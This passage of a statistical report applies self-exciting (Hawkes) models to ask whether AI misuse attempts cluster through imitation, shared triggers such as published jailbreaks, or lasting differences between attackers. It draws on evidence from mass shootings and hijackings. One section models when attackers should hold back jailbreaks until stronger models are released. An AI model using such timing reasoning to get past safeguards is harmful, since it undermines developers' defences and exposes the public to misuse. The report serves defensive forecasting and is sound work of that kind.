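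$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-nk}(nk)^{k-1}}{k!} .$$

For $n=0.5$, 61% of background attempts trigger no others and 18% lead to exactly one more. But 8% of clusters have at least five attempts, and about one in 70 has at least ten.

When $n$ is below 1, every burst eventually dies out because each generation is smaller on average than the one before. With $n=0.5$, the expected sizes of the first three generations after a single attempt are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. As $n$ approaches 1, the generations shrink more slowly and the clusters become much larger, averaging 10 attempts at $n=0.9$ and 100 at $n=0.99$. Small errors in $n$ therefore matter far more when $n$ is high. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 enlarges the average cluster by an eighth, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it. Even at $n=0.9$, 41% of background attempts trigger nothing, so an analyst who sees one attempt pass without imitators has learned little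 about whether $n$ is 0.5 or 0.9.

If each attempt triggers more than one other on average, a burst may never end. At an average of 1.5, a cluster started by a single attempt has a 42% chance of dying out, and otherwise it grows without limit. Real clusters can't grow forever, but an average above 1 could describe the first weeks of a fad.

### Quieter years and worse years

Suppose two analysts agree that there are 2 attempts a year on average. The first thinks attempts are independent, and the second thinks $n=0.5$ and the background rate is 1 a year. They also agree on expected harm, provided that imitations are as likely to succeed and as damaging as originals. But the second analyst expects the number of attempts to vary much more from year to year.

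The contagious process is overdispersed. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, show that the variance-to-mean ratio of the counts, over periods much longer than the effect of an attempt, is

$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{(1-n)^2} .$$

This ratio is 4 for $n=0.5$, compared with 1 for a Poisson process. When clusters arrive independently, the ratio equals the average squared cluster size divided by the average cluster size. Here the average size is 2 and the average squared size is 8, because a few clusters are very large.

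If every cluster ends in the year in which it began, a year without attempts is simply a year without background attempts. The chance of that is $e^{-1}$, or 37%, while for independent attempts it is $e^{-2}$, or 14%. A formula discussed in *On the Generalized Poisson Distribution* gives the other chances. If $\theta$ is the expected number of background attempts in a year, the chance of $k$ attempts is

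$$P(k)=\frac{\theta(\theta+kn)^{k-1}}{k!}\,e^{-\theta-kn} .$$

| Attempts in a year | Independent | Contagious, $n=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 37% |
| 1 or 2 | 54% | 36% |
| 3 or 4 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 to 7 | 5% | 8% |
| 8 or more | 0.1% | 5% |

Contagion makes years with no attempts and years with many attempts more common, and years in between less common. A year with eight or more attempts occurs once in 20 years instead of once in about 900. Some clusters continue into the next calendar year, which slightly reduces the difference. If triggered attempts follow after an average delay of one month, the chance of a year with no attempts is 34% and the variance-to-mean ratio for yearly counts is 3.5.

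A period without attempts is therefore less reassuring if attempts are contagious. Suppose a developer will rule out an average of 2 attempts a year once it has gone so long without one that a gap of that length would have only a 5% chance under that average. If attempts are independent, this takes a year and a half. If $n=0.5$, it takes three years. A record with no attempts also gives information only about the background rate. It can't show how many imitators a first attempt would have, because there has been no attempt to imitate.

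The second analyst should also change her forecast when an attempt occurs. The first always expects 0.17 attempts in the coming month. With the one-month delay, the second expects 0.10 after a long quiet spell and 0.49 right after an attempt. A developer who trusts the second analyst might therefore keep fewer staff on call most of the time and quickly call in more after any publicized attempt.

### Estimating the branching ratio from counts

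Hardiman and Bouchaud turn the variance formula around to estimate $n$ from a record of events:

$$n\approx 1-\sqrt{\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{variance}}} .$$

The analyst needs only the number of events in each period, not the shape of the fading curve. But if the periods are short, many imitations fall into a later period than the attempts that inspired them, and the estimate is too low. In the example with a one-month delay, monthly counts have a variance-to-mean ratio of only 1.64, which would give an estimate for $n$ of 0.22 instead of 0.5. Hardiman and Bouchaud had enormous amounts of data on price changes in a heavily traded stock-market future, and their estimate still kept rising towards 1 as they lengthened the periods. Records of AI misuse are far too sparse to check the estimate this way.

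The formula is also valid only if contagion is the only cause of overdispersion. The earlier example of quiet and busy months involved no imitation, but the formula would give it a branching ratio of 0.2 because its variance-to-mean ratio is 1.56. Hawkes showed in 1971 that a process whose rate rises and falls for outside reasons can have exactly the same average rate and correlations over time as a self-exciting one, so statistics based on those quantities cannot be used to distinguish the two.

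An analyst can instead look for evidence that one attacker knew of another, but similarity between their attacks is weak evidence of this. Mohiyeddini discusses the trial of Andrea Yates, a Texas woman with a psychotic illness who killed her children in 2001. The prosecution's expert testified that a television drama had shown a similar crime shortly before, and prosecutors suggested that she had copied it. No such episode existed, and an appeals court reversed her conviction. Mohiyeddini proposes inferring influence only from a dated change after the exposure, such as a new and distinctive detail in someone's plans. Conversations with an AI model are dated, so a developer might be able to check whether a user's requests changed after an attack was in the news. This check would still miss people who already knew of the attack when they opened their accounts.

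### Limits of the model

Hawkes suggested his process for epidemics "in large populations", where one more case barely reduces the number of people who can still catch the disease. The pool of people willing to attempt a particular attack may be much smaller. Suppose 40 people would consider an attack, each would try it at most once, and the first attempt inspires 0.5 others on average. Once 20 have acted, half of the potential imitators are gone, and a further attempt inspires only 0.25. A small pool also prevents the unlimited growth that the basic model predicts when $n$ is above 1. If $n=1.5$ at the start and news reaches everyone equally, a large outbreak ends after about 58% of the pool has acted. Daw and Pender mention a model that includes this effect by combining the Hawkes process with a standard epidemic model.

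The basic model probably approximates casual misuse better, where the pool may contain millions of people who can each try many times. The pool matters more for rare attacks that take a lot of effort, though its size is not fixed. In Surette's account, coverage of crimes creates the pool, so a spectacular attack could add more people than it removes.

Imitators may also be less able than the people they copy. If original attempts succeed 10% of the time and imitations 4%, and half of all attempts are imitations, then 2 attempts a year yield 0.14 successes on average instead of 0.2. Clumsy attempts probably also get less attention and so inspire fewer others. The model can allow for this by letting events differ in how strongly they trigger others, as *Hawkes Processes with Stochastic Excitations* (Lee, Lim and Ong, 2016) does. If the original triggers 0.5 attempts on average but each imitation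 only 0.25, the average cluster has 1.67 attempts instead of 2.

This reason for optimism may be weaker for AI misuse than for other crimes. A person who copies a burglary still needs the burglar's skill, but one who copies a set of prompts can get much of the same help from the model as the person who wrote them. Imitators also aren't always less dangerous. Mass shooters who seek fame presumably pay the most attention to their predecessors, and they kill more than twice as many people on average as other mass shooters.

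The basic model also assumes that an attempt can only raise the rate of later ones. But an attempt can lower the rate if it leads to arrests, better security or a repaired safeguard. Laub and his coauthors give the example of speeding tickets, which make a driver more careful for a while, so the tickets are spaced further apart than they would be by chance. Some versions of the Hawkes process allow events to lower the rate in this way.

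Daw and Pender's own model suits the case where defenders remove the cause of imitation. Each event raises the intensity by a fixed amount for a random length of time, and then the whole increase disappears at once. They compare this to a burst water pipe that strains its neighbours until someone repairs it. Suppose each attempt reveals a method that attracts imitators at a rate of 3 a year until the developer blocks it, which takes two months on average. Then $n$ is 0.5, and a background rate of 1 a year leads to a total of 2 attempts a year. If the developer needs only one month, $n$ falls to 0.25 and the total to 1.33. Faster blocking would do less to stop people who copy for fame or who have learned only that such an attack can succeed, because they could look for another method.

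## The case that shared triggers cause the clusters

Misuse attempts could cluster because people react to the same event rather than imitate one another, just as people on a street open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. A published jailbreak, a new hacking tool or a more capable model reaches many people in the same week, and some of them act on it.

A shared trigger differs from imitation because the event that prompts the attempts is not itself a misuse attempt. A researcher who posts a jailbreak isn't trying to cause harm, so the attempts that follow have a shared trigger. If others learn a jailbreak from reports of a criminal's attack, they are imitating him. Real cases can involve both. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms followed the same leak of hacking tools, but the makers of NotPetya had also been able to watch WannaCry spread.

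### A rate that jumps and then fades

In the simplest model of a shared trigger, the intensity is constant until the trigger at time $t_0$. It then jumps by $J$, and the increase fades at rate $\delta$:

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+J\,e^{-\delta(t-t_0)}\qquad\text{for } t\ge t_0 .$$

The trigger adds $J/\delta$ attempts on average. Past attempts don't appear in the formula, so the branching ratio $n$ is zero.

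Suppose the background rate is 1 attempt a month, and an average of five other people are waiting for a jailbreak that gets past a model's safeguards. Someone publishes one, and each of those people takes a month on average to hear of it and begin. The expected rate of attempts jumps from 1 to 6 a month, then falls because fewer people are left to act, even if the jailbreak works as well as ever. The expected number of attempts is 4.2 in the first month, 2.2 in the second and 1.4 in the third.

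For an analyst who knows the date of the jailbreak, these attempts are a Poisson process with a changing rate. An analyst who doesn't know it sees overdispersed counts. If triggers arrive at random at a rate of $\rho$ a year and each adds $m$ attempts on average, the variance-to-mean ratio over long periods is

$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}}=1+\frac{\rho m^2}{\mu+\rho m} .$$

Shared triggers can produce exactly the same ratio as imitation. In the earlier example of contagion, a background rate of 1 attempt a year and a branching ratio of 0.5 gave 2 attempts a year and a ratio of 4. If instead nobody imitates anybody, but a jailbreak brings in six extra attempts about once every six years, the same background rate again gives 2 attempts a year and a ratio of 4.

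### True and apparent contagion

Some triggers don't fade. A more capable model may permanently raise the rate of attempts, and some groups may make more attempts than others year after year. Statisticians noticed long ago that such lasting differences can be mistaken for contagion.

Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, studied accidents among munitions workers. They described two ways the counts could depart from pure chance. An accident could change a worker's later risk, or workers' risks could differ from the start. They compared accident counts for nearly 650 women who made shells for five weeks against a Poisson distribution and against a model in which each woman had her own fixed risk.

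| Accidents | Women | Same risk for all | Risks that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

The model with differing risks fitted far better than the Poisson distribution. But Greenwood and Yule's rough approximation of the other case, where an accident changes later risk, also fitted tolerably. They thought both factors probably contributed.

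Three years later Eggenberger and Pólya started from the opposite assumption, that each event makes another more likely, and arrived at the same distribution. William Feller pointed out the coincidence in 1943, as Coly, Yao and colleagues (2016) recount in *Distributions to model overdispersed count data*. Statisticians call clustering "true" contagion when events cause other events, and "apparent" or "false" contagion when it comes from lasting differences.

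To see how the two can coincide, suppose an analyst follows many extremist groups that average one attempt a year each. In Pólya's version, all the groups start out alike. After $k$ attempts in $t$ years, a group's intensity is

$$\lambda=\frac{1+dk}{1+dt} ,$$

where $d$ is the strength of the contagion. With $d=1$, a group that makes no attempt in its first year drops to half an attempt a year, and a group that makes three rises to two a year. In Greenwood and Yule's version, each group has a rate that never changes, but the rates vary between groups with a mean of 1 and a variance of $d$. With $d=1$, either version gives a 50% chance of no attempts in the first year, 25% for one, 12.5% for two, and so on.

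Even the exact dates of the attempts would not distinguish the two versions. An observer who doesn't know a group's fixed rate has to estimate it from the group's record, and the best estimate after $k$ attempts in $t$ years is the same fraction. Both versions therefore give the same forecast from any history.

Feller uses the example of football in *On the Theory of Stochastic Processes, with Particular Reference to Applications*. Goals per game look contagious, which could mean that scoring makes a team more likely to score again, or only that some teams are better than others. He concludes that none of the distributions then in use "permits the conclusion that the phenomenon described is contagious."

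The right response depends on which version is true. *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness* (Bates and Neyman, 1952) mentions employers who tried to keep accident-prone people out of dangerous jobs by hiring those with few past accidents, which makes sense if the differences between people last. Similarly, if a few groups make most misuse attempts, a developer gains most by watching those groups, and keeping their attempts out of the news does little to reduce the total.

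Pólya's contagion is unusual because the effect of an event doesn't fade within weeks, whereas the effect of a news story probably would. Short-lived imitation makes attempts cluster in time more than they would at a fixed rate, but a shared trigger does too, so the dates of the attempts aren't enough to tell the two apart.

Flawed records can also produce clusters. Coly and colleagues list reporting rates and data quality among the causes of overdispersion. After a jailbreak makes the news, a developer may search its logs more carefully and find more attempts, even if the number of attempts hasn't risen.

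### Errors from leaving one explanation out

A model can include both explanations. Koyama and Shinomoto (2020), in *The statistical physics of discovering exogenous and endogenous factors*, use the intensity

$$\lambda(t)=\nu(t)+n\sum_{t_i<t}\phi(t-t_i) .$$

Here $\nu(t)$ is a background rate that outside events raise and lower, and $\phi$ describes how an attempt's influence is spread over time. The method can find a changing background, events triggering other events, both, or neither.

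Analysts who assume a constant background rate tend to mistake changes in that rate for triggering. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) estimates that about 41% of movements in a Japanese stock-index future were triggered by earlier ones, using a background rate that could change within tens of minutes. Models with a constant or overly smooth background rate gave higher estimates. In a cyberattack simulation from *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, 2023), leaving the publication of software flaws out of the model gave an estimated branching ratio of 1.04, when the true value was 0.71.

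Ignoring lasting differences has a similar effect. In simulations from *A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures* (2026), a model that ignored differences in patients' background rates could misclassify background seizures as triggered. It also overestimated how long each seizure's influence lasted. An analyst who pools determined groups with occasional offenders could make both errors about misuse attempts.

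An analyst who looks only for outside triggers can also make the opposite error and find them where there are none. Koyama and Shinomoto took events from a self-exciting process with a constant background and fitted a model that allowed only for outside changes. Once $n$ exceeded about 0.29, the fitted rate rose and fell as if something outside were driving it. With a steady flow of AI news, some announcement will usually come shortly before a busy month, even if it didn't cause the increase.

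Modest changes in the background can also be impossible to track. Suppose attempts average one a month, and the true rate drifts above and below that average by about half an attempt a month, with each drift lasting about a month. By Koyama and Shinomoto's criterion, the best estimate of the rate is then a constant. If each drift lasted four months, an analyst could begin to track it.

With enough data, the dates of events can sometimes distinguish an outside surge from a period of stronger triggering. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, looked for periods in which each event triggered more than one other. In simulations of purely external surges, the method wrongly reported such a period less than 1% of the time when it selected whichever of the two explanations better fit the data. But a wrong assumption about how long an event's influence lasts could still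 make an outside surge look like triggering. The method also needs many events, so a record of a dozen known attempts is far too small. Detecting an excess over one that is half as large takes about four times as many events.

### Attackers who know one another

Records of who talks to whom are not enough to show whether one misuse attempt caused another. Suppose a forum member makes an attempt in March, and another member who often exchanges messages with him makes one in April. The second may have copied the first. But both may have the same grudge, which drew them to the forum and would have led each of them to make an attempt anyway. The March attempt is evidence that the first man has the grudge, his friendship with the second is evidence that the second has it too, and a man with the grudge is more likely to make an attempt in April. Attempts by friends would therefore be correlated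 even if neither man influenced the other.

In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) prove that if a hidden trait affects both people's friendships and their behaviour, nobody can measure contagion from observation alone without strong additional assumptions. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help. Even a careful study of an online service, which matched users on 46 characteristics, could not rule out the influence of one it hadn't measured.

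The direction of a friendship doesn't show whether one person influences the other either. Suppose Ann follows Bob but he doesn't follow her, and her behaviour tracks his more closely than his tracks hers. Some researchers had argued that he must then be influencing her, but Shalizi and Thomas found the same asymmetry in a simulated network without any influence. It can arise when the people whom others follow differ systematically from their followers, which is quite likely on a forum where beginners follow experts.

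They illustrate the possibilities with the question parents ask, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might jump after Joey because he is copying him, or because they became friends through a shared taste for thrills. Or both could be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was collapsing and jumping was safer than staying. Restraining Joey would stop Ian only if Ian is copying him.

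The collapsing bridge is a shared trigger, and friends are especially likely to encounter the same triggers. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding and describes it as nearly ubiquitous in social networks. Two forum members who attack in the same month have probably read the same posts about jailbreaks.

### Evidence that could tell them apart

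The most obvious evidence comes from triggers with known dates. If attempts rise after each of twenty published jailbreaks and not at other times, the jailbreaks probably contributed to the rises. The dates should come from a source that doesn't depend on the attempts, such as a list of all jailbreaks published in a year. Timing can still mislead if people publish jailbreaks because attackers are already using them, in which case the rise may begin before publication.

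A rise in attempts after the trigger doesn't rule out imitation, because a jailbreak might inspire two attempts that then inspire four more. If every jailbreak were equally attractive, an analyst could test for imitation by checking whether an unusually busy first month tends to precede a busy second month, since a shared trigger alone wouldn't produce that link.

But some jailbreaks attract more attempts than others. Suppose half of them draw two extra attempts on average and half draw eight, with the same one-month delay as before and no imitation. If a jailbreak draws one extra attempt in its first month, it probably belongs to the weaker half, and the analyst should expect about 0.9 more after that. If it draws five, it almost certainly belongs to the stronger half, and she should expect about 2.9 more. Each additional early attempt goes with about half an additional later one, as if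 each attempt had inspired half of another. This is Greenwood and Yule's problem, with jailbreaks in place of workers. Rating each jailbreak's usefulness before anyone knows how many attempts followed would help correct for it.

Traces of copying can be more convincing evidence of contagion, but only if the copied detail comes from the earlier attempt. People who use the same published jailbreak will send similar prompts even if they don't know of one another. If a second attacker reuses the wording of the first one's ransom note, he must have seen that note or a source they both used. Even then, he may have copied only the method.

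The best evidence would come from chance differences in publicity. An attack that coincides with an earthquake gets less coverage than a similar attack in a quiet week. If imitation matters, fewer attempts should follow the less-covered attack. If attempts cluster because of a shared trigger, such as a new jailbreak, the difference in coverage should have little effect. This comparison avoids Shalizi and Thomas's problem because an earthquake is unrelated to the grudges or skills of potential attackers. It requires many attacks and large enough differences in coverage to matter.

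Analysts could also use chance differences in exposure to the trigger. Suppose a jailbreak works on one company's model but fails on a similar model for an accidental technical reason. A rise in attempts on the first model alone would suggest that the jailbreak caused it. If attempts rose on both, that would suggest that news of the jailbreak encouraged people in general, although some would probably try it on the second model without knowing it fails there.

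### Attackers who wait for a better model

Attempts can also cluster because attackers choose when to act. A July 2026 essay, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, argues that people who find a strong jailbreak may save it for a more capable model. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and fix, so an attacker may prefer to wait until they can gain more from using it.

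The essay makes this precise with a small model. The chance that an unused jailbreak still works halves every $h$ months. Using it today is worth 1 unit to the attacker, and the value grows by another unit every $\tau$ months, the time in which AI capabilities double. After a wait of $\Delta$ months, the expected value is

$$U(\Delta)=2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right) .$$

Waiting another month pays as long as the value grows by a larger percentage than the chance of a working jailbreak shrinks. The two balance at

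$$\Delta^*=\frac{h}{\ln 2}-\tau ,$$

or, if this is negative, the attacker should act at once. The essay sets $\tau$ at 4.3 months, based on how fast the length of software tasks that AI can complete was doubling according to the research organization METR. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. With that figure, someone whose jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months should wait about 14 months. By then it has only a 45% chance of still working but is worth 4.8 units, so waiting has raised the expected value from 1 to 2.2. With a half-life of 2 months, the holder should use it immediately. The dividing line is a half-life of about 2.5 months.

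These results depend heavily on how value grows. According to the essay, it could level off or rise faster than the model assumes. If value doubled every 3.6 months instead of growing by a fixed amount, anyone whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than 3.6 months would always gain by waiting another month, and so would never use it.

This model assumes that capabilities improve smoothly, so attackers have no reason to favor a particular day. In practice, developers release AI models in steps, and holding a saved jailbreak between releases adds risk without adding capability. Suppose a new AI model comes out every six months and each release delivers all the growth in capability since the last. Everyone whose jailbreak has a half-life between 9 and 12 months then does best to act on the day of the second release, a year from now. With smooth growth, the same people would act at various times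 between 9 and 14 months from now. The best date is also the same for people who find such a jailbreak later in the year, so a year's worth of discoveries could be used in the same week.

Such a burst would differ from the one after a published jailbreak, because many of the attempts would have happened anyway. Attackers would have postponed them from the months before the release, so a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly count them as new. Some attempts could still be new. The essay suggests that skilled attackers who now find AI too weak to bother with may start using it once it improves, and may bring stronger jailbreaks than those seen so far.

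The argument holds only if attackers are patient. A criminal who needs money now, or who fears arrest within the year, has less reason to wait. If a reward loses half its value to him with every three months of delay, even a jailbreak with a 12-month half-life is worth using at once. The essay compares saved jailbreaks to undisclosed software flaws, for which it cites a median lifetime of about five years. According to the formula, an attacker should hold a jailbreak with a half-life that long for almost seven years before using it. A state intelligence service might conceivably wait that long, but a ransomware gang is unlikely to.

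Competition is a bigger problem. Other attackers enter the model only as one reason a jailbreak may stop working, and its half-life doesn't depend on what they are expected to do. Suppose two people hold the same jailbreak with a 12-month half-life, new AI models come out every six months as before, and whoever uses the jailbreak first ruins it for the other. If both wait a year, each has an even chance of being first and can expect 1.1 units. Either would do better to act at the six-month release, which is worth 1.9 if the other still waits. If both plan to act then, each can expect only 0.94, less than the 1 unit from acting today, so a single known rival is enough to reduce the wait from a year to nothing.

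Holders of different jailbreaks have less of this problem, but one holder's attack could still lead the developer to strengthen its safeguards in general. Others might then hurry to use their own jailbreaks before the stronger safeguards are in place. In that case, attempts would trigger further attempts without any imitation.

The essay gives no example of an attacker who has held back a jailbreak. It describes this as reasonably likely for some well-funded groups, but also notes that new models sometimes fall to very common jailbreaks. An attacker has no need to save a rare technique if a common one will work. Bursts on release days are therefore most plausible from a few patient groups with techniques that nobody else is likely to find.

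## Does a publicized attack cause imitation? Evidence from mass shootings, hijackings and terrorism

Researchers have studied imitation among attackers most closely in mass shootings, hijackings and terrorism. These attacks happen on known dates and usually make the news, so researchers can measure whether one attack raises the rate of others.

### Mass killings in the United States

*Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2015) fitted a self-exciting model to several lists of American attacks. The main list, from USA Today, has 232 incidents from 2006 to 2013 in which at least four people died, not counting the killer. The killer used a gun in 176 of them. The model's background rate followed a running average of the data, so that a slow rise or fall over the years would not be mistaken for imitation.

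One study estimated that each mass killing with a gun triggers 0.30 others, with an average delay of 13 days. If so, about three in ten such killings would not have happened when they did without an earlier one. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0.12 to 0.56 further killings and 4 to 47 days. For 188 school shootings, nearly all of which are missing from the USA Today list of mass killings, the estimate was 0.22 further shootings each, again with a delay of about 13 days.

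Towers and her coauthors found no significant contagion among shootings that killed at most three people, and suggest that such shootings are too common to cause a sensation. But the contagion estimate for these shootings was 0.28, almost the same as for mass killings, with an interval from 0 to 0.62. The data are therefore too noisy to show that less deadly shootings inspire fewer imitators.

Attacks that were close in time were not especially close geographically. This fits imitation through national news better than imitation through local gossip, but a shared nationwide trigger would produce the same pattern. The model includes no measure of news coverage, and the researchers acknowledge that they tested only for contagion "by whatever means".

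In *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, Lankford and Tomek reached the opposite conclusion from the same 232 killings. They generated 500 sets of random dates and found that the real killings were no more clustered than the random dates. They also compared killings that received different amounts of public attention and found no evidence of short-term contagion, though they thought that copycats might act after longer delays.

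*Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* (Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez, 2018), a reply to Lankford and Tomek, argued that their test was not sensitive enough. They had counted how many killings came within 14 days of the one before, but a mass killing happened every 12.5 days on average, so most would meet that criterion by chance. Random dates put 69% of killings within 14 days of another, while the contagion model puts 71% there, which matches the actual figure. In the model, contagion mostly moves killings from the second week into the first few days, which a count over the full two weeks can't detect.

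When Towers and her coauthors compared the gaps between killings day by day, the contagion model fitted clearly better than random dates. It also fitted better for 102 killings between 2014 and October 2017 that were not used to build either model. This is good evidence that the killings cluster, but weaker evidence of contagion. The contagion model also allowed the background rate to change, while the random model kept it constant, which may explain some of the difference in fit. Only 62% of the later killings came within 14 days of another, slightly fewer than expected by chance, so the case for contagion depends on an excess in the first few days after a killing.

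Douglas King and Sheldon Jacobson of the University of Illinois sided with Lankford and Tomek. In *Random Acts of Violence* (2017), they report that 323 mass killings from 2006 to 2016 were evenly spread over the decade. Within categories such as family killings and public killings, the time since the last killing did not seem to help predict when the next would come. But clusters that last a week or two can be evenly spread over a decade. Dividing the killings into categories also leaves fewer in each, and hides any case in which a public shooting prompts someone to kill his family.

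Monthly counts would be a simple way to check. The estimate for all 232 killings is that each one triggers 0.28 others, with an average delay of 13 days. If that is right, the variance-to-mean ratio of monthly counts should be about 1.5. Chance alone would rarely push the ratio above 1.2 in a record of almost eleven years.

### How the definition changes the estimate

Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, estimated how a shooting's effect on later ones changes with time, without assuming that it fades along a particular curve. Their method starts with a guess at the probability that each earlier shooting triggered a given one, or that none did. It uses these probabilities to estimate the background rate and the effect over time, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the probabilities settle.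 Boyd and Molyneux applied the method to four lists of American mass shootings.

| List | Shootings | Further shootings triggered by each | Share of these within two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign, 2005–2013 | 477 | 0.90 | 23% |
| Stanford, 1999–2016 | 262 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Gun Violence Archive, 2012–2020 | 2,669 | 0.66 | 90% |
| Mother Jones, 1999–2020 | 92 | 0.46 | 2% |

The lists have very different entry rules. The Gun Violence Archive includes any incident in which at least four people are shot, even if nobody dies, and it includes gang violence. The magazine Mother Jones requires at least three deaths, and it required four until the government changed its definition. It is hard to believe that imitators of the shootings on one list act almost entirely within two weeks while imitators of those on another almost never do, although contagion could differ between these kinds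 of violence.

A likelier explanation is that Boyd and Molyneux assumed a constant background rate. The Gun Violence Archive records more than one mass shooting a day in summer and fewer than one every two days in January. If the background rate is assumed to be constant, it looks as if a shooting in July sets off the many others that month. In the Mother Jones list, 40% of the shootings fall in the last five of 21 years, so a slow rise in the rate could look like imitation after a delay of many months. Boyd and Molyneux agree that a changing background rate might fit better.

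They give a different explanation for the gap between their estimates and those of Towers and her coauthors. They argue that an exponential curve that captures the strong effect of the first two weeks fades too fast to capture imitation months later. This may explain part of the gap. The two papers' estimates are close for the first two weeks, when the 2015 estimate for killings with guns implies 0.20 further killings and the Brady list also gives 0.20. The estimates differ for the following months, when imitation is hardest to separate from drift in the background rate.

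Boyd and Molyneux also let the effect vary with the number of people killed or injured. If news coverage causes imitation, the shootings with the most victims should inspire the most imitators. In the Gun Violence Archive, a shooting with four victims triggers an estimated 0.58 others, and one with ten or more triggers only 0.13. The Stanford list has a similar pattern. Few shootings have ten or more victims, so the estimates are rough, but they fit a seasonal rise in ordinary gun violence better than imitation of famous massacres. Gang retaliation could also make ordinary shootings cluster, but normally within one city, and Boyd and Molyneux found almost no effect of distance.

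### News coverage as a cause

Directly comparing news coverage with later shootings would be misleading, because shootings cause coverage and a busy election campaign can reduce it. In *The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings*, Jetter and Walker (2018) looked for something that reduces coverage but doesn't otherwise influence potential killers. They chose deaths from extreme temperatures and wildfires anywhere in the world, which leave the evening news less time for shootings.

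"The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings" compared shooting coverage on ABC World News Tonight, the most-watched American evening news programme, with mass shootings recorded in the Gun Violence Archive between January 2013 and June 2016. Shootings took up 3.7% of the programme's time on average. A direct comparison showed no link between coverage and the number of mass shootings in the following week. But when the analysis used only the changes in coverage caused by disasters, which displaced news about shootings, each additional percentage point of coverage led to 0.83 more mass shootings in the following week. By this estimate, average coverage explains 55% of all mass shootings in the period. The effect peaked after about a week and was gone after twelve days. The same method showed no link between coverage and shootings in the week before, which coverage could not have caused.

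The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. By this estimate, an average evening of coverage would lead to three mass shootings in the following week, so seven such evenings would lead to about 21 a week, but only about five occurred. The estimate makes sense only if one evening's coverage represents several days of coverage, which is plausible because disasters also last for days. Leaving out 2016, an election year, lowers the share of shootings explained by coverage from 55% to 32%. When Jetter and Walker count deaths instead of shootings, the share rises to 96%, which would leave almost nothing for other causes to explain.

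The link between disasters and coverage also depends heavily on a few days. When Jetter and Walker dropped the few days with the most disaster deaths, that link became weaker than economists usually require for this method, though the estimated effect of coverage changed little.

In the final version, *News coverage and mass shootings in the US*, Jetter and Walker (2022) switched to the USA Today list, extended the period to 2006–2017, and used different disasters, namely 158 earthquakes, epidemics and volcanic events in countries where many Americans live. Coverage still increased mass shootings, and the effect now lasted three to four weeks. The direction of the result stayed the same despite these large changes, which is reassuring, but how long the effect lasts remains uncertain.

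Jetter and Walker also tried to find out why coverage has this effect. It did not raise the number of murders in general, so it doesn't seem to make killing more acceptable to everyone. Mass shootings were more likely after anniversaries of the most notorious ones, which suggests that people imitate particular attacks. *News coverage and mass shootings in the US* also reports that shootings were no rarer on the days of the Super Bowl, the Olympics or the Academy Awards, when a killer would have to compete for attention. Jetter and Walker conclude that fame is not the main motive. That test is rather weak, since someone who wants fame may not plan around the television schedule, and an attack during the Super Bowl might get more attention than usual.

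### Whether restraint would help

Jetter and Walker advise journalists to report less on mass shootings. Their evidence is about the amount of coverage, not its content, so it doesn't show whether leaving out the killer's name and face would be enough. If they are right that fame matters little, withholding the name would do less than shortening the report. They also note that American media have mostly not become more cautious, so there is little experience to learn from.

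Newspapers have more experience with restrained reporting of suicides than of attacks. In 1987 newspapers in Vienna agreed to report suicides on the city's underground less dramatically, and the number of these suicides fell sharply. The evidence comes from one city without a comparison group, but the fall came soon after the change and lasted.

*Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* (2024) fits an epidemic model to American data on deaths and helpline calls after two celebrity suicides. In the fitted model, after the actor Robin Williams died in 2014, awareness of suicide deaths led people already considering suicide to act at roughly three times the previous rate. It led other people to start considering suicide at more than a thousand times the previous rate. The model attributes the surge to contagion, so these figures can't prove that contagion caused it, but they support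 Surette's view that coverage can create new potential imitators as well as prompt existing ones to act.

### Hijackings and the effect of success

Lists of mass shootings are nearly useless for learning whether failed attacks inspire imitation, because an attack usually has to cause several casualties to be listed. Official records of hijackings do include failed attempts, which are common.

The best-known analysis is sociologist Robert Holden's 1986 study of hijackings in the United States from 1968 to 1972. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) summarizes his results. Each successful hijacking for transport, usually to Cuba, triggered 0.75 further attempts of the same kind, half of them within 60 days. Each successful hijacking for ransom triggered two, half of them within 44 days. Failed hijackings triggered none, and American hijackers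 did not respond to hijackings abroad. A hijacking generally counts as successful in this research if the hijackers take control, either reach their destination or escape by parachute, and are not caught or killed on landing.

Holden attributed 85% of ransom attempts to earlier ones, which implies a branching ratio of about 0.85 and an average cluster of about seven attempts. If each success led to two further attempts, that ratio implies a success rate a little above 40%. Had every attempt succeeded, the growth would have been endless. For transport hijackings, the triggered share was 53%, which implies an average cluster of about two attempts.

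The most famous ransom hijacker, who used the name D.B. Cooper, extorted $200,000 in November 1971 and parachuted from the plane. The police never found him, and ransom hijackings peaked the following year. His hijacking showed others a method that could work and bring in a large sum. However, Holden's figures come from the biggest wave of hijackings in American history, so his estimates of imitation are likely to be higher than they would be for an ordinary crime in an ordinary year.

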